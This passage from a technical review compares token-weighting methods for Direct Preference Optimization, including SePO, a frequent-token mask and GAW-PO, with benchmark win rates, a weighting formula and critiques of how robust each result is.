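Several other methods avoid learning the mask and the policy together. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first trains a separate model with DPO and uses its log-ratios to score the tokens. The final model then trains only on the highest-scoring tokens. This method, SePO, imposes sparsity with a fixed quota, so a quota of 30% gives 70% of the tokens a weight of zero, regardless of how many matter.

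*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses a language model to judge the two responses and takes the token weights from the model's attention when it gives its verdict. Like other attention weights, these may not explain the verdict. *PORT* (2026) is designed for unreliable labels and estimates each token's quality from the model's own predictions across a batch of examples.

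### Ignoring the most common tokens

A much simpler approach is to ignore common tokens. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, count how often each token occurs in 4,000 training pairs. Any token that makes up more than 0.2% of the text gets a weight of 0, and all others get 1. This masks about 50 distinct tokens, including "the", "is", commas and line breaks. The model still reads them, but their log-ratios are left out of the loss.

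In one dataset of human comparisons, 69 distinct tokens made up 55% of the text in the responses and 86% of the text shared by the two responses in a pair. To check whether such tokens carry information about preferences, Saini and colleagues edited the responses and used a small reward model to pick the better one. Its picks matched the human choice 67.8% of the time on complete responses. When only the common tokens were left, agreement fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Agreement was 61.4% when they removed the common tokens and 56.7% when they removed the same number of tokens at random.

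They then compared several methods on two open models from 2024. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| SePO | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| SparsePO | 51.1 | 51.4 |
| Frequency mask | 52.8 | 53.1 |

Saini and colleagues give uncertainties of about 0.5 to 0.7 points for each figure. If these are standard errors, SparsePO leads DPO by only 1 to 1.5 standard errors on each model, while the frequency mask leads by about 3 or 4.

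The frequency mask did better than two methods that learn their weights from preferences, even though it uses no information about which response won. A token-weighting method can therefore improve a model without identifying the tokens that decided the judge's choices. The training labels in this experiment also came from a reward model that scored whole responses, so the win rates aren't evidence of what people pay attention to.

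The result depends heavily on how many tokens are masked. On Llama-3-8B, masking the 50 most common tokens raised the win rate from 50.4% to 53.1%, but masking 25 lowered it to 48.2% and masking 100 lowered it to 42.7%. If common tokens were just noise, masking the 25 most common should have helped a little. Because the gain appeared only at 50, it should be repeated on other models before anyone relies on it.

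A fixed list also can't take context into account. In a related count on another dataset, the tokens above the cutoff for Llama 3 included the digits 1 to 4. A wrong digit can be the only reason someone rejects a solution to a maths problem, but this mask would ignore it.

### Tokens that training shouldn't push down

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rejected solution in which one number is wrong but the arithmetic around it is useful. DPO lowers the probability of the whole solution. GAW-PO weights only the tokens of the rejected response, according to whether lowering a token's probability would also make the chosen response less likely.

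For each rejected token, the algorithm computes the gradient of its log-probability and takes the dot product with the gradient for the chosen response. It does the same with the average gradient for all the chosen responses in the data, and keeps the larger result, sₜ. A large positive value means that lowering the token's probability would work against good responses. The weight is

wₜ = σ(−sₜ / max |s|),

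where the maximum covers all the tokens in that rejected response. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.27, 0.5 and 0.62. Gradients over all the parameters of a large model would take too much computation, so the algorithm uses a small set of added parameters. It computes the weights once, before training, so the model can't alter them to lower its loss.

GAW-PO's scaled scores lie between −1 and 1, so its weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. None is zero, and the largest is at most 2.7 times the smallest. GAW-PO therefore does not assume that few tokens matter. Its weights also mean something different from state importance, because a low weight marks a token that is useful elsewhere, whether or not the judge noticed it.

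Dutulescu and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, on about 209,000 preference pairs. Across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, GAW-PO averaged 0.97 points more than DPO and 0.65 more than the best of the other methods. When they lowered β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, DPO's results fell sharply while GAW-PO's kept improving.

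Part of GAW-PO's gain may come from lowering the weight of all rejected tokens, rather than from choosing the right ones. DPO gives every token a weight of 1, but GAW-PO lowers the weight of every rejected token by at least 27% and leaves the chosen tokens at 1. In the earlier gradient example, a constant weight of 0.5 on the rejected response would change the chosen response's log-probability by 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 instead of −1. The rejected response would also become slightly more likely, with its log-probability rising by 5 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.5. Training with the same weight on every rejected token would show how much of GAW-PO's gain depends on telling the tokens apart.
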